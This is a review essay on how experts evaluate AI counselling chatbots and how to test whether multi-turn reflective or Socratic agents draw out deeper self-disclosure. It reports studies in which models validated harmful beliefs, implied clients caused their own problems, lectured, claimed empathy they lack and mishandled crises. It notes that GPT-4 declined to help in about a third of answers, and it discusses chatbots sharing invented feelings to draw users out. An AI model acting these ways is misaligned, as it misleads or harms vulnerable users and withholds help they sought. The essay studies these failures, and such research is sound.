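An experienced counsellor can notice faults that automatic raters miss, such as a good question asked two turns too early. But counsellors' verdicts depend heavily on what researchers show them. In 2025, one group of professionals rated chatbots' answers above those of licensed therapists, while another group listed 15 ways chatbots broke the ethical rules of counselling. The models were of roughly the same generation, but the first group read single replies and the second followed whole conversations.

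### What each choice can reveal

Anyone who wants expert ratings has to decide who will rate, what they will read and how they will record their opinion. Each decision makes some faults easier to see and others harder:

| Choice | Makes visible | Can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | How a reply feels to the reader | Missing or misused technique |
| Many experts, few transcripts each | The profession's average view | How one expert reasons across cases |
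| One expert, many transcripts | Large differences between versions | Whether anyone else would agree |
| Raters who don't know the author | Quality, apart from opinions about AI | How clients react to knowing it is AI |
| Single replies | Tone, accuracy, dangerous advice | Repetition, timing, forgotten details |
| Whole sessions | Whether the agent uses the client's answers | Which sentence caused a problem |
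| Live conversation | How the agent copes with a shrug or an objection | Differences between agents, because no two conversations match |
| One overall mark | Which version the rater prefers | Why |
| Narrow scales with described levels | Which skill is weak | Faults that nobody thought to list |
| Written reasons | Unexpected faults | How common they are |

In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 people read replies that ChatGPT and 13 therapists had written to couple-therapy scenarios. They generally rated ChatGPT higher on key principles of therapy and could rarely tell who had written what. These results show that the replies came across well, but not that they would help a couple.

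Experts' own involvement in a study can also bias their ratings. The counsellor who scored PsyProbe had counselled the same clients, and the nine people who rated the Socratic Inquiry Framework had played the clients themselves.

Using a single outside expert avoids this problem, but doesn't show whether another expert would agree. In *TherapyGym* (2026), one clinician scored ten sessions by a chatbot before extra training and ten after it, without knowing which were which. The average score on a scale of cognitive therapy skill rose from 0.19 to 0.69. Scores within each set hardly varied (standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.04), so the clinician may have recognised two kinds of session and scored them by kind rather than individually.

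Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote a response matters because many counsellors distrust AI. Of the 22 experts in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, eight had a negative or very negative view of AI in counselling and none had a very positive one. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, the researchers told participants only that they would rate answers to mental health questions, and asked who had written each answer after all the ratings were in. The 23 therapists and 150 members of the public were not good at guessing, like the psychiatrists who read polished counselling transcripts.

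When Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) piloted expert scoring of simulated sessions for *Ψ-ARENA*, they found that scores also fluctuated with the rater's mood and fatigue. They instead had the sessions ranked by two psychology graduates, who discussed each case until they agreed, so the study could not measure how far the two had initially disagreed.

### A hundred professionals and single replies

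Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench*, took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public website where licensed therapists answer anonymous questions. They compared the therapist's answer with the most upvotes to answers from three models. A hundred trained mental health professionals each rated 20 answers, without knowing that a model had written any of them. Five people rated each answer, which gave 2,000 evaluations on six dimensions:

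| Author | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Factual consistency (1–4) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 3.70 | 1.36 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Online therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 17% |

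All three models beat the therapists overall, though Gemini was no more empathic and only Llama was reliably more specific. The therapists' replies were a weak comparison because they were short public posts to strangers, which is not how therapists would talk to their own clients.

The last column shows how often raters flagged an answer for advice that only a professional who has assessed the person should give. GPT-4 occasionally recommended particular antidepressants, and all three models suggested techniques such as CBT or mindfulness exercises. Raters flagged the therapists' answers more often than any model's, although Li and colleagues treat such advice as a safety problem of the models. GPT-4's low figure may partly reflect caution, since in about a third of its answers it declined to help and recommended a professional.

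Raters also had to explain their scores and copy out the sentences that influenced them. Of the poorly rated answers, 67% of Llama's and 47% of the therapists' generalised or made assumptions without enough context. An agent that writes complex reflections risks doing the same.

Li and colleagues gave the same answers to eight automatic raters, which scored them too generously. The raters gave nearly every model answer full marks for factual accuracy, and gave the lowest possible toxicity score even to answers that experts had flagged. All eight ranked Gemini above GPT-4, whereas the experts ranked GPT-4 higher, but the experts' scores were too close (3.28 against 3.26) to count this against the raters. The raters' failure to find bad sentences is more serious. Among sentences that at least two experts had flagged, seven of the eight raters found none of the toxic ones, and no rater found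 more than 38% of the medical advice in any one author's answers.

Ten of the professionals then wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults, and eight models answered each question three times. Most models speculated about the person's symptoms in over two thirds of their answers to the questions meant to provoke this. They made unsupported assumptions in 32% to 80% of answers to another set of questions. These percentages are rough because GPT-4.1 counted the faults. One professional checked 96 of the answers, and GPT-4.1's ratings matched theirs only 73% of the time.

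### Eighteen months with whole conversations

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues at Brown University followed seven peer counsellors from May 2023 to October 2024 for *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. The counsellors, who were trained in CBT techniques, wrote prompts to make models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 act as CBT counsellors. They tested the prompts in 110 sessions, with themselves as the clients, and discussed what went wrong at weekly meetings. The researchers also replayed 27 public transcripts of human counselling, with a model writing the counsellor's replies, and gave the resulting sessions to three licensed psychologists to judge.

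Not all of the 137 sessions were rated. For 110 of them, the researchers analysed 60 group discussions instead of the conversations themselves. In the other 27, the client's words were already fixed, so the client couldn't object to anything the model said.

From this material the researchers compiled 15 kinds of ethical violation. Seven concern listening and questioning:

| Violation | What the practitioners saw |
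|---|---|
| Conversational imbalance | Long replies that turned the session into a lecture |
| No guided self-discovery | Solutions imposed before the client could reflect |
| Validating unhealthy beliefs | Agreement with harmful ideas about the client or others |
| Gaslighting | Suggestions that clients were causing their own problems |
| Rigid method | Very different thoughts all labelled "black-and-white thinking" |
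| Dismissing lived experience | Generic advice, and forgetting what the client had said earlier |
| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand" |

The other eight include bias, encouraging users to see the agent as a companion, and mishandling crises.

One case shows how a listening agent can validate too much. A client felt that their father acted as if he wished they had never been born. The agent acknowledged this as a very significant pain. When the client spoke of being a burden, it replied that this was a heavy burden to bear. All three psychologists thought the agent had made things worse by supporting the belief instead of challenging it. Both replies could count as reflections, and the first even called the belief a feeling. But the client heard only agreement, because the agent never asked what the father had said or done.

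In another session, a client from the Global South had broken family rules and felt sad at having hurt their mother. The agent told them that their self-worth remained intact whatever anyone else did, which didn't address their worry about their mother. A reply such as "You hate seeing her hurt" would have responded to that worry.

The practitioners also disliked how the agent steered the conversation. One psychologist said the chatbot "has the mic for so much of the time" that collaboration disappears. Another said it would lecture clients into changing. The complaint of gaslighting is especially relevant to Socratic agents. CBT often looks at how a client's own behaviour keeps a problem going, but if the agent says this too early, or states it as a conclusion, the client may take it as blame.

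Unlike the other findings, "deceptive empathy" depends on a principle. The practitioners counted any claim by the program to feel or understand as deception. Developers who disagree can ignore this category, while those who agree can usually remove the problem by having the program phrase its reflections about the client ("You're scared they saw something"), without "I".

The list shows what can go wrong, but not how often. The researchers were looking for violations, the psychologists knew they were reading a model's replies, and there is no comparable count for human counsellors. The models are also old.

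### What counsellors praise and fault

For a direct comparison of technique, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, had 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots answer the same scripted messages from two fictional clients. The researchers then coded what each reply did:

| Average per therapist or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
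|---|---|---|
| Words | 393 | 1,415 |
| Asking the client to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Naming the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The therapists next read conversations with three of the chatbots and commented aloud. They praised the chatbots for validating, normalising and reflecting, and preferred short, conversational replies. They criticised the chatbots for asking too little, never checking whether the client had understood, and giving generic advice. One therapist said the chatbots' directive tone was like a trainee's. Another explained why questions matter: "When we come to our own conclusions, we're more likely to believe them."

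Rephrasing advice as a question is not enough. One therapist wanted to replace a suggestion by asking whether the client had thought of telling their family what made the girlfriend a good match, which is gentler but still a suggestion.

Scholich and colleagues tested chatbots from May 2024, and the complaint about questions has since changed. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians interviewing simulated patients asked no question in 9% of their messages, while the model asked at least one in every message. Baldo and colleagues found many cases in which current models kept probing a topic after the client had said enough, when human therapists moved on to something practical. The models continued exercises that a therapist had begun but rarely started one themselves.

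Experts who read whole sessions often praise the agent's structure but criticise its judgement. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) had ten clinicians rate 48 simulated sessions in which a chatbot helped a depressed client plan rewarding activities. On scales from 0 to 6, the clinicians gave 5.9 for safety and 5.6 for clarity, but only 4.1 for rapport. The chatbot completed every phase, but it accepted almost anything the client proposed, including an evening nap, without asking whether it was suitable. The clinicians rated the clients' difficulty at only 1.2. In the two sessions where a client kept asking for general tips or asking "What if that doesn't help?", the chatbot failed to keep the session on track.

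In written comments on counselling dialogues generated by *Graph2Counsel* (2026), experts described similar weaknesses. They said even the best dialogues ran predictably from check-in to problem to technique to homework, with turns of unnaturally even length. The worst dialogues repeated phrases, ignored the client's questions, mentioned things nobody had said and failed to assess suicide risk.

### Why the two kinds of rating diverge

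Experts who judge a single reply sensibly reward clear suggestions, because the person will get no second reply. In CounselBench, the most common fault in GPT-4's poorly rated answers was feedback that was vague or hard to act on. The reply "You froze, and you think everyone now knows. What did your manager do afterwards?" would probably lose marks for the same reason, but in a session it works well because it leads the client to mention the March figures.

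Some faults also appear only over several turns. "That sounds really painful" is kind the first time, but if the agent says it whenever the client repeats that their father wished they had never been born, it becomes agreement with that belief. Counsellors need more than one message to see that the agent has forgotten what the client said earlier or answers each new thought with the same technique.

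The rupture study falls between the two formats. Its experts read dialogues of about five turns in which the client had become withdrawn or annoyed, then rated the next reply from ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3. The replies averaged 2.99 out of 5. Several experts called them a good first step after a rupture but not a repair. Some objected that the models assumed the client's feelings when they should have asked.

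The format can't explain the whole gap, because the studies also used different comparisons and questions. In CounselBench, raters compared models with forum posts, while the Brown practitioners compared them with professional standards. No study has had the same experts judge an agent's replies one at a time and then judge the full session.

People who prefer a model's replies may not trust the model. In the survey of 150 users and 23 therapists, both groups rated the models' answers as clearer and more supportive, yet 74% of participants would still go to a human therapist.

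### When experts disagree

Averaging many ratings helps only if the raters mean roughly the same thing by a good reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 replies to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists shared a rubric and had practised using it, but their agreement on the eight scales ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

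In interviews, each psychiatrist explained their scores with a consistent philosophy, but the three philosophies were incompatible. One psychiatrist put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third prioritised the person's culture. An average of their scores would therefore not reflect any one psychiatrist's judgement.

Agreement among raters in CounselBench was 0.72 to 0.83. They compared four very different answers to the same question, which is easier than giving an absolute mark to a single reply.

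Clinicians can agree when they judge how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), their agreement was about 0.77 with a rubric that ties ratings to specific behaviour and sorts it into levels such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". An automatic rater using the rubric agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. When it differed from a clinician, the most common mismatch was that it gave a rating of serious potential for harm to behaviour the clinician considered best practice, so automatic raters aren't always lenient.

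Coarse categories also raise agreement, sometimes artificially. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three clinicians rated 267 replies as adequate or inadequate on seven dimensions, with 96% exact agreement. If nearly all the replies were adequate, agreement would be high whatever the raters' standards. The paper also reports 100% majority agreement, which is guaranteed when three people choose between two options.

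### A protocol for comparing two agents

Suppose a developer wants to know whether experts prefer an agent that reflects and asks to one that gives supportive replies. The following plan would test this in live conversations:

1. Build both agents on the same current model, with the same safety rules and length limit. Put equal effort into the two prompts, because beating a badly written supportive agent proves little.
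2. Write 30 client profiles, and make at least ten of them vague, resistant or keen on plain advice. Train 30 people to play one profile each, in a 25-minute text session with each agent. Half should meet the supportive agent first. This gives 60 sessions in 30 matched pairs.
3. Have human counsellors hold text sessions with ten of the same role-players. Kuhlmeier and colleagues had no human sessions to compare with, so they couldn't say how their chatbot's scores related to a clinician's.
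4. Recruit 15 outside counsellors, some trained in CBT and others in client-centred work or motivational interviewing. Five of them read each pair. Kuhlmeier and colleagues' clinicians needed roughly 20 minutes per session, so the work would take each counsellor about eight hours, spread over several days.
5. Remove names and don't tell raters which agent is which or what the study is testing. Raters will notice that one counsellor asks more, so ask them at the end who or what they think wrote each session.
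6. Show each rater the agent's first reply and collect a mark before they read on. Comparing it with the mark for the whole session would test directly whether the two diverge.
7. Use a few narrow scales with a description of each level. They could cover the accuracy of reflections, whether questions build on the client's answers, timing, comfort, useful information, and the handling of doubtful beliefs. Scales that covered only questioning would decide the result in advance.
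8. Ask which of the two sessions the rater would want for a client of their own, and why, with the lines that decided it.

Before the main study, five raters should score the same few pilot sessions to estimate how well they agree. If r is the agreement between single raters, the reliability of an average over k raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Kuhlmeier and colleagues found r = 0.55 in a subset of 18 sessions that a second clinician rated, which would give 0.86 with five raters. With r = 0.25, about what Kiuchi and colleagues' experts achieved, five raters would give only 0.63, and it would take 12 to reach 0.80. If agreement is low because a scale is unclear, rewriting the scale would cost less than hiring seven more counsellors.

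The main result could be the number of pairs in which most of the five raters prefer the reflecting agent. With 30 pairs, most raters would have to prefer it in at least 21 for the result to be unlikely by chance (a two-sided test at the 5% level). If experts prefer it in three out of four cases, the study has about an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. If they prefer it in two out of three, the study would probably fall short, and the developer would need about 70 pairs for the same 80% chance.

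Safety ratings need separate treatment because an average will hide a sentence that only one rater in five marks as dangerous, so someone should follow up every flag. When raters disagree about a pair, a short interview with each can show whether the scale was unclear or whether they hold different views of good counselling. In the rupture study, for example, one expert considered validation the chatbots' main strength, while another said that it might miss what the client felt. A developer can fix an unclear scale, but if the raters' views differ, the developer has to choose one and say which the agent follows.

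## Testing whether many turns draw out deeper self-disclosure

Expert counsellors can judge an agent's questions, but finding out whether those questions led the client to open up requires looking at the client's messages. Developers of reflective and Socratic agents often claim that their agents' questions have this effect. The claim is plausible, because a comforting message gives the client little reason to write more, while a question calls for an answer. But tests of it can easily mislead, because longer conversations tend to contain more personal remarks simply by being longer.

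### Breadth and depth

Self-disclosure means choosing to tell someone about oneself. In 1973 the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory, which describes how self-disclosure changes as two people get closer. The theory separates breadth, the range of topics someone talks about, from depth, how private the information is. Colleagues might discuss only work and the weather, while close friends cover more topics and share more private information about each. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, a study of how people respond to human-like agents, the deepest layer consists of strong emotions, particularly painful ones such as fear.

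The client who froze could disclose more broadly by going on to talk about their rent, their sleep and their sister's wedding, or more deeply by staying with the meeting and saying they had been afraid of being found out since school. Socratic questioning focuses on one belief, so it should affect depth more than breadth.

Altman and Taylor described relationships in which both people disclose. *Personally speaking*, a paper on self-disclosure to conversational assistants, defines reciprocity as answering a disclosure with an equally intimate one. Counsellors rarely do this, and a program has no private life to reveal, so a counselling conversation may not deepen over time as a friendship does.

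Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, divide depth into four levels, with an extra category for messages that disclose nothing. The client who froze might write something at each level:

| Level | What the client reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about themselves | "Thanks, that makes sense." |
| 1 | Public facts | "I work in finance. I presented the budget on Tuesday." |
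| 2 | Preferences and everyday personal information | "I like explaining numbers, but I prefer small meetings." |
| 3 | What something means to them | "I want to run the team one day, and I'm not sure if that's for me or to prove a point." |
| 4 | Emotional vulnerability | "I feel sick before every meeting, because one day they'll see I've been faking it." |

A language model rates the self-disclosure in each message from level 1 to level 4. It marks the information, thoughts and feelings in the message as absent, slight or deep. A message with none of the three is level 1, and one with only slight disclosures is level 2. If one of the three is deep, the message is level 3, and if two or three are deep, it is level 4.

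By this rule, "I froze in the meeting, so everyone knows I'm incompetent" is probably level 3, because the thought is deep and the client names no feeling. People who come for help often start near the top of the scale, so tests of a counselling agent leave it little room to draw out anything deeper.

*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) uses a different scale, which runs from 0 to 3 and reserves the top level for subjects such as mental health struggles, strong shame or losing a job. "I was fired in March" would get the top level on this scale, even if the client said it flatly. Kwok and colleagues' rule would probably make it level 3 of 4, because only the information is deep. Average depths from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same scale.

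### Words, pronouns and depth

Coding depth takes time, so many researchers count something simpler, such as the words a client writes or how often they use "I" and "my". The reasoning is that people who are opening up tend to elaborate and to talk about themselves. But the counts can point in quite different directions from the depth, as three more messages from the client who froze show:

| Message | Words | First-person pronouns | Depth |
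|---|---|---|---|
| "I got to the meeting early, I set up my laptop, I handed out my slides, I checked my notes, and then I started on the budget for the second quarter, which I had finished the night before." | 38 | 9 | 1 |
| "My mind went blank, and all I could think was that they'd finally caught me." | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| "Dad used to say that people who hesitate are hiding something." | 11 | 0 | 3 |

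The first message has the most words and pronouns, but someone else in the room could have reported nearly all of it. The third has no first-person pronouns, yet it may explain why ten seconds of silence felt like an admission of guilt. Word and pronoun counts are a reasonable sign of engagement, but they are a poor substitute for reading the messages.

### No direct test so far

The obvious experiment would randomly assign people to receive a single supportive reply or have a multi-turn conversation that uses reflective listening or Socratic questioning, then compare how deeply they disclosed. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, though several studies include part of the design.

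*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) compares one turn with several, but it studies the agent's replies rather than the user's disclosure. In its example, a 16-year-old reveals that his girlfriend is pregnant. When a model received the whole post at once, its reply balanced guidance and reassurance. When a simulated user revealed the same story over several messages, the model began with practical advice and ended by telling the user he would be an amazing dad. The story came from an existing post, so the conversation could not bring out anything the boy hadn't already written.

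The survey experiment in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) has a more useful structure, comparing people who answered each question once with people who also got follow-up prompts from an AI, such as "Could you be more specific?" The researchers also asked how frustrating the survey was, as a test of a questioning agent should. However, the survey covered subjects such as people's jobs and the news, where fuller answers are rarely more vulnerable.

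People were more willing to keep talking to PsyProbe than to plain GPT, but someone can enjoy a long conversation without revealing much.

### An agent for people in two minds about their diet

*Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* has the most detailed figures on clients' own messages. Researchers at the University of Illinois built its agent, CounselLLM, for people who know they eat badly but haven't decided to change. The agent is Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with a prompt that contains a description of a motivational interviewing counsellor, notes on diet and theories of change, and sample exchanges from real counselling sessions.

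The sample exchanges had the largest effect. The researchers gave five versions of the model 27 short statements from ambivalent people and counted how often each reply invited the client to consider how a healthy diet would fit their self-image. The unmodified model did this 0.52 times per reply. Versions with only the role description and the notes did it 0.22 to 0.37 times, and the version that also had sample exchanges did it 1.52 times. This fits evidence from STEPS that describing a therapy in a prompt isn't enough to get a model to practise it. The full version also affirmed clients more than two human counsellors did.

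In a second study, 24 people each had two conversations of up to ten minutes about different dietary problems, one with CounselLLM and one with the same model running on a plain prompt, in varying order. Both agents could reply many times, so the study compares two styles of conversation rather than a single reply with a longer exchange.

| Average | Plain prompt | CounselLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 10.1 | 11.7 |
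| Words per message from the participant | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| First-person pronouns per message | 1.52 | 1.95 |
| First-person pronouns per word | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| Emotional tone (−1 to 1) | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The researchers concluded that CounselLLM drew out richer and more self-referential disclosures. But the fourth row, which divides the third by the second, is almost the same for both agents. People wrote longer messages to CounselLLM but used "I" and "my" at about the same rate with both agents, so the pronoun count gives no information beyond the word count.

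The difference in length is also small compared with how much people varied. The standard deviations were 19.7 words for CounselLLM and 13.2 for the plain agent, which combine to about 16.8. A gap of 4.8 words is therefore about 0.29 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size between two separate groups, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.287² ≈ 190

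The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting the gap. A study in which everyone uses both agents needs fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison. If the lengths of a person's messages to the two agents correlated at 0.5, about 95 people would be enough. With 24 people, the chance of detecting the gap would be roughly one in four. The researchers planned their sample around larger effects on other measures, and they report no significance tests for length, pronouns or tone.

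The more positive tone is hard to interpret as deeper disclosure. The deepest disclosures tend to be about fear or shame, so the tone might have become more negative if CounselLLM had drawn them out. Reading time may also explain some of the difference in length. Participants complained that the plain agent wrote long, dense paragraphs, and reading these left them less time to write in a ten-minute session.

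CounselLLM's effects on motivation are more convincing. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's intention to change their diet immediately rose significantly more after CounselLLM than after the plain agent. Their knowledge of healthy eating and their views of its benefits and obstacles hardly changed. The researchers also coded what people said about changing. In the last third of the conversations, participants made 19 commitments to change and no arguments against it with CounselLLM, but argued against it 20 times with the plain agent. One participant found it uncomfortable when CounselLLM asked how their sugar habit fitted the person they wanted to be, but took the problem more seriously afterwards.

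These results measure people's intentions minutes after a conversation with an agent that praised them often (124 affirmations across the sessions, against 23 from the plain agent). Some participants may have answered to please the agent or the researchers watching their shared screens. The coding also measured how far people leaned towards change, which is separate from how private their messages were.

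### What deepened disclosure between couples

Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, coded depth directly. They are a different team from the one that studied pauses. They recruited 36 couples, and the partners in each couple joined a group chat from separate places. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 asked both partners about a day they remembered as close to perfect, a dream they had never pursued, and something about them that people often miss. The researchers randomly assigned 12 couples to each of three versions:

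- The first chatbot only asked the three questions.
- The second also gave reasons for the questions, picked up details from people's answers, kept a warm tone and made clear that they could skip anything.
- The third did all of this and also asked partners to respond to each other, for example by saying what they could do to support the other's dream.

Two coders scored the answers to the three questions for information, thoughts and feelings. Couples with the second or third chatbot disclosed more deeply than couples with the first on all three scales, and the difference between the second and third was not significant. Only couples with the third chatbot felt closer to each other afterwards.

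The researchers describe the first group's conversations as resembling small talk, but those couples answered the same personal questions as everyone else, so the gain came from how the chatbot framed the questions and responded to the answers. Support seems to have helped people explore, which complicates the contrast between supporting a client and exploring with them. However, the supportive replies in this study reflected what people had said as well as comforting them, unlike a typical "I'm sorry, that sounds hard."

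The extra prompts in the third group asked people about their partner, whereas a Socratic agent asks people about themselves, so we can't infer from this group that follow-up questions don't deepen disclosure.

The study is also a limited analogue of counselling because people were opening up to a partner they already loved, and the chatbot kept to positive memories and hopes. Chat time differed widely between the groups, with medians of 12.5, 32.5 and 79.5 minutes. The analysis treats the 72 participants as independent, although partners were answering each other and one partner's openness probably encouraged the other's. With only 12 couples per group, this makes the results look more certain than they are. The paper also contradicts itself on whether couples with the second chatbot wrote more words than couples with the first, so we can't tell from its word counts whether length and depth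 rose together.

### Reflections without questions

*A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025) tested listening separately from asking. A robot asked 60 people the same nine questions, starting with whether they would like to be famous and later asking for their most terrible memory. With 20 people, the robot only asked the questions. With another 20, it also made sounds such as "uh-huh" or "oh no" while they talked. With the last 20, it made the sounds and then reflected each answer in about 28 words, having been instructed not to ask anything in the reflection. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 3, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two people who checked a tenth of them.

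| Median | Questions only | With sounds | With sounds and reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount people said | 249 | 499.5 | 625.5 |
| Depth of information | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.29 |
| Depth of thoughts | 2.00 | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| Depth of feelings | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.76 |

Tran and colleagues label the first row as utterances, but the figures are probably word counts, since they are so large for nine answers. People said two and a half times as much to the robot that reflected, while their depth score for feelings rose by a third of a point. A comparison of the three groups found no reliable difference on any of the depth scales. A second test found a steady rise from the first group to the third for information and for feelings. Both results were just under the 5% threshold (4.9% and 4.6%), and neither would remain significant after correcting for the three scales tested.

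Reflections also added little beyond what the sounds had already done. They may slightly increase how much feeling people express, but this study is too small to tell. People did rate the reflecting robot a better listener, at 3.4 out of 4, compared with 2.45 for the robot that only asked questions. The robot moved on to the next scripted question whatever people said, so the study can't show what happens when a question follows from the last answer.

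### Chatbots that disclosed first

In a 2018 experiment by Ho and colleagues, 98 people chatted online about either their feelings or plain facts. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was a person, but a human wrote all the replies. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, an essay on a companion chatbot, people who thought they were talking to a chatbot benefited as much as those who thought they were talking to a person, and disclosing feelings helped more than disclosing facts. This suggests that deeper disclosure is worth eliciting, but the experiment doesn't show how an agent can elicit it, because the researchers told people what kind of thing to disclose.

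In 2020, Lee and colleagues tested one way to elicit deeper self-disclosure by having 47 people talk to a chatbot for three weeks, in three groups that got different styles of conversation. People disclosed more deeply when the chatbot shared feelings and experiences of its own, and this lasted all three weeks. In a later study, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional partway through, and people still disclosed as deeply as before when they were alone with the chatbot.

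More recent studies have found similar results. Park, Park and Seo, in *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, compared two chatbots that asked students identical questions about stress. Students described their sources of stress more concretely to the chatbot that shared its own worries first. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, a model's answers to personal questions contained more self-disclosure than people's answers, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more, though the correlation was modest (0.24). However, *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reviews another study in which a chatbot's deep disclosures failed to create intimacy.

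A counselling agent shouldn't use this method, since it would have to invent the worries it shared. The Brown practitioners objected even to milder claims such as "I understand". But models write phrases like "I know how that feels" without being told to. If a reflective agent writes more of them than the agent it is compared with, people may open up because it seems frank rather than because of its questions.

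### Why long conversations look deeper

A long conversation gives people more chances to disclose. Suppose each client message has an independent 10% chance of reaching level 4, whatever the agent does. Ten messages then have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one level-4 disclosure. A researcher who compared the deepest message in each conversation would wrongly conclude that a ten-turn agent was far better at drawing people out than a one-turn agent.

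Averaging the depth of each message can produce the opposite error. Suppose one client writes a single paragraph about freezing, feeling ashamed and having felt like a fraud since school. Another says the same things in three short messages, with "yes" and "I suppose so" in between. The paragraph would score level 4, but the short messages would average much lower. The scale in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* has this problem because it scores each message in isolation.

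People who stay in a conversation also differ from people who leave. If 60 out of 100 people always write at level 2 and the other 40 always write at level 3, their first messages average 2.4. If 40 of the level-2 writers leave by the fifth message, the average rises to about 2.7, although nobody has opened up more. The Socratic version of SleepPathfinder showed that dropout on this scale is realistic.

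Novelty could inflate the results of a single session, as some people will tell a new kind of program things just to see how it responds. Many people also disclose to a machine because they don't expect it to judge them. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites research in which people were more willing to share personal information with an agent when they thought it was run by a machine rather than a person. This effect can't explain a difference between two agents that people know to be programs, unless one seems more judgemental. A Socratic agent might, since Liu and colleagues found that evidence questions without empathy met the most resistance.

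### A two-by-two experiment

An experiment could separate these causes by varying the number of replies and the style of reply independently. It would have four groups:

| | Supportive | Socratic |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | The agent comforts and makes a suggestion, then the person writes on alone. | The agent reflects and asks one open question, then the person writes on alone. |
| Many replies | The agent comforts or makes a suggestion after every message. | The agent reflects and asks open questions one at a time, each based on the last answer. |

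The group that gets one Socratic reply is there to test whether one good question is enough.

The researchers could run it as follows:

1. Recruit adults who have a real worry but aren't in crisis, and tell them that they will write to an AI and that researchers will read the text without their names. Start with a short practice chat on a neutral subject, so that the novelty wears off a little.
2. Ask everyone to describe their worry in a first message, before the agent has said anything. Then assign people to groups at random. The first message shows how open each person was to begin with, and the analysis can adjust for it.
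3. Give everyone the same 20 minutes. People in the one-reply groups spend the remaining time writing as much or as little as they like.
4. Use the same model and the same length limit for each reply in all four groups, and forbid the agent from claiming feelings or experiences.
5. Afterwards, join everything each person wrote after the first reply into a single text and remove the agent's messages. Two coders who don't know the groups or the purpose of the study then rate the depth of the whole text. The researchers should also ask the coders to guess the group, because phrases such as "to answer your question" will sometimes give it away.
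6. Include everyone in the analysis, even people who left after the first reply.

Reflections complicate the fifth step. If the agent writes, "You're scared they saw something you've been working hard to hide", and the client answers, "Yes", the answer means nothing without the agent's message. Read with that message, it admits something painful, but in the agent's words and perhaps out of politeness. The simplest solution is to code depth from what clients add in their own words, then have other coders repeat the scoring with the agent's messages visible. If the Socratic agent scores higher only in the second version, its clients may be agreeing with its reflections rather than disclosing more themselves.

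The researchers should also check that each agent kept to its style. Kwok and colleagues found that a model's replies change with what the user has already disclosed, so the Socratic agent could drift from questioning into reassurance in the conversations where users disclose most deeply.

The pattern of results would matter more than any single difference:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
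| Both many-reply groups disclose more deeply | People open up to a partner that keeps responding, and the style of response matters little. |
| Both Socratic groups disclose more deeply | A good question is what helps, and one may be enough. |
| Only the group with many Socratic replies discloses more deeply | Building each question on the last answer is what helps. |
| Both supportive groups disclose more deeply | Comfort makes people feel safe, and questions may put them off. |
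| No group discloses more deeply | Twenty minutes of writing about a worry may do as much as any agent. |
| People write more with many replies, but no more deeply | The agent gets people to elaborate without getting them to confide. |

The third result would be the best evidence for the reflective and Socratic agents in this field, but it needs the most participants. About 380 people would be enough to detect an average increase in depth of 0.29 standard deviations from many replies, or from Socratic ones, because each of these comparisons uses half the participants against the other half. The third result requires showing that extra replies help more in one style than in the other, and detecting a difference of the same size there takes four times as many people, or about 1,500. If the group with many Socratic replies were half a standard deviation ahead of three equal groups, about 500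 people would be enough. *How Personification and Interactivity Influence Stress-Related Disclosures to Conversational Agents* (Sannon, Stoll and colleagues, 2018) had 441 people share a recent stressful experience, so a study of that size is feasible.

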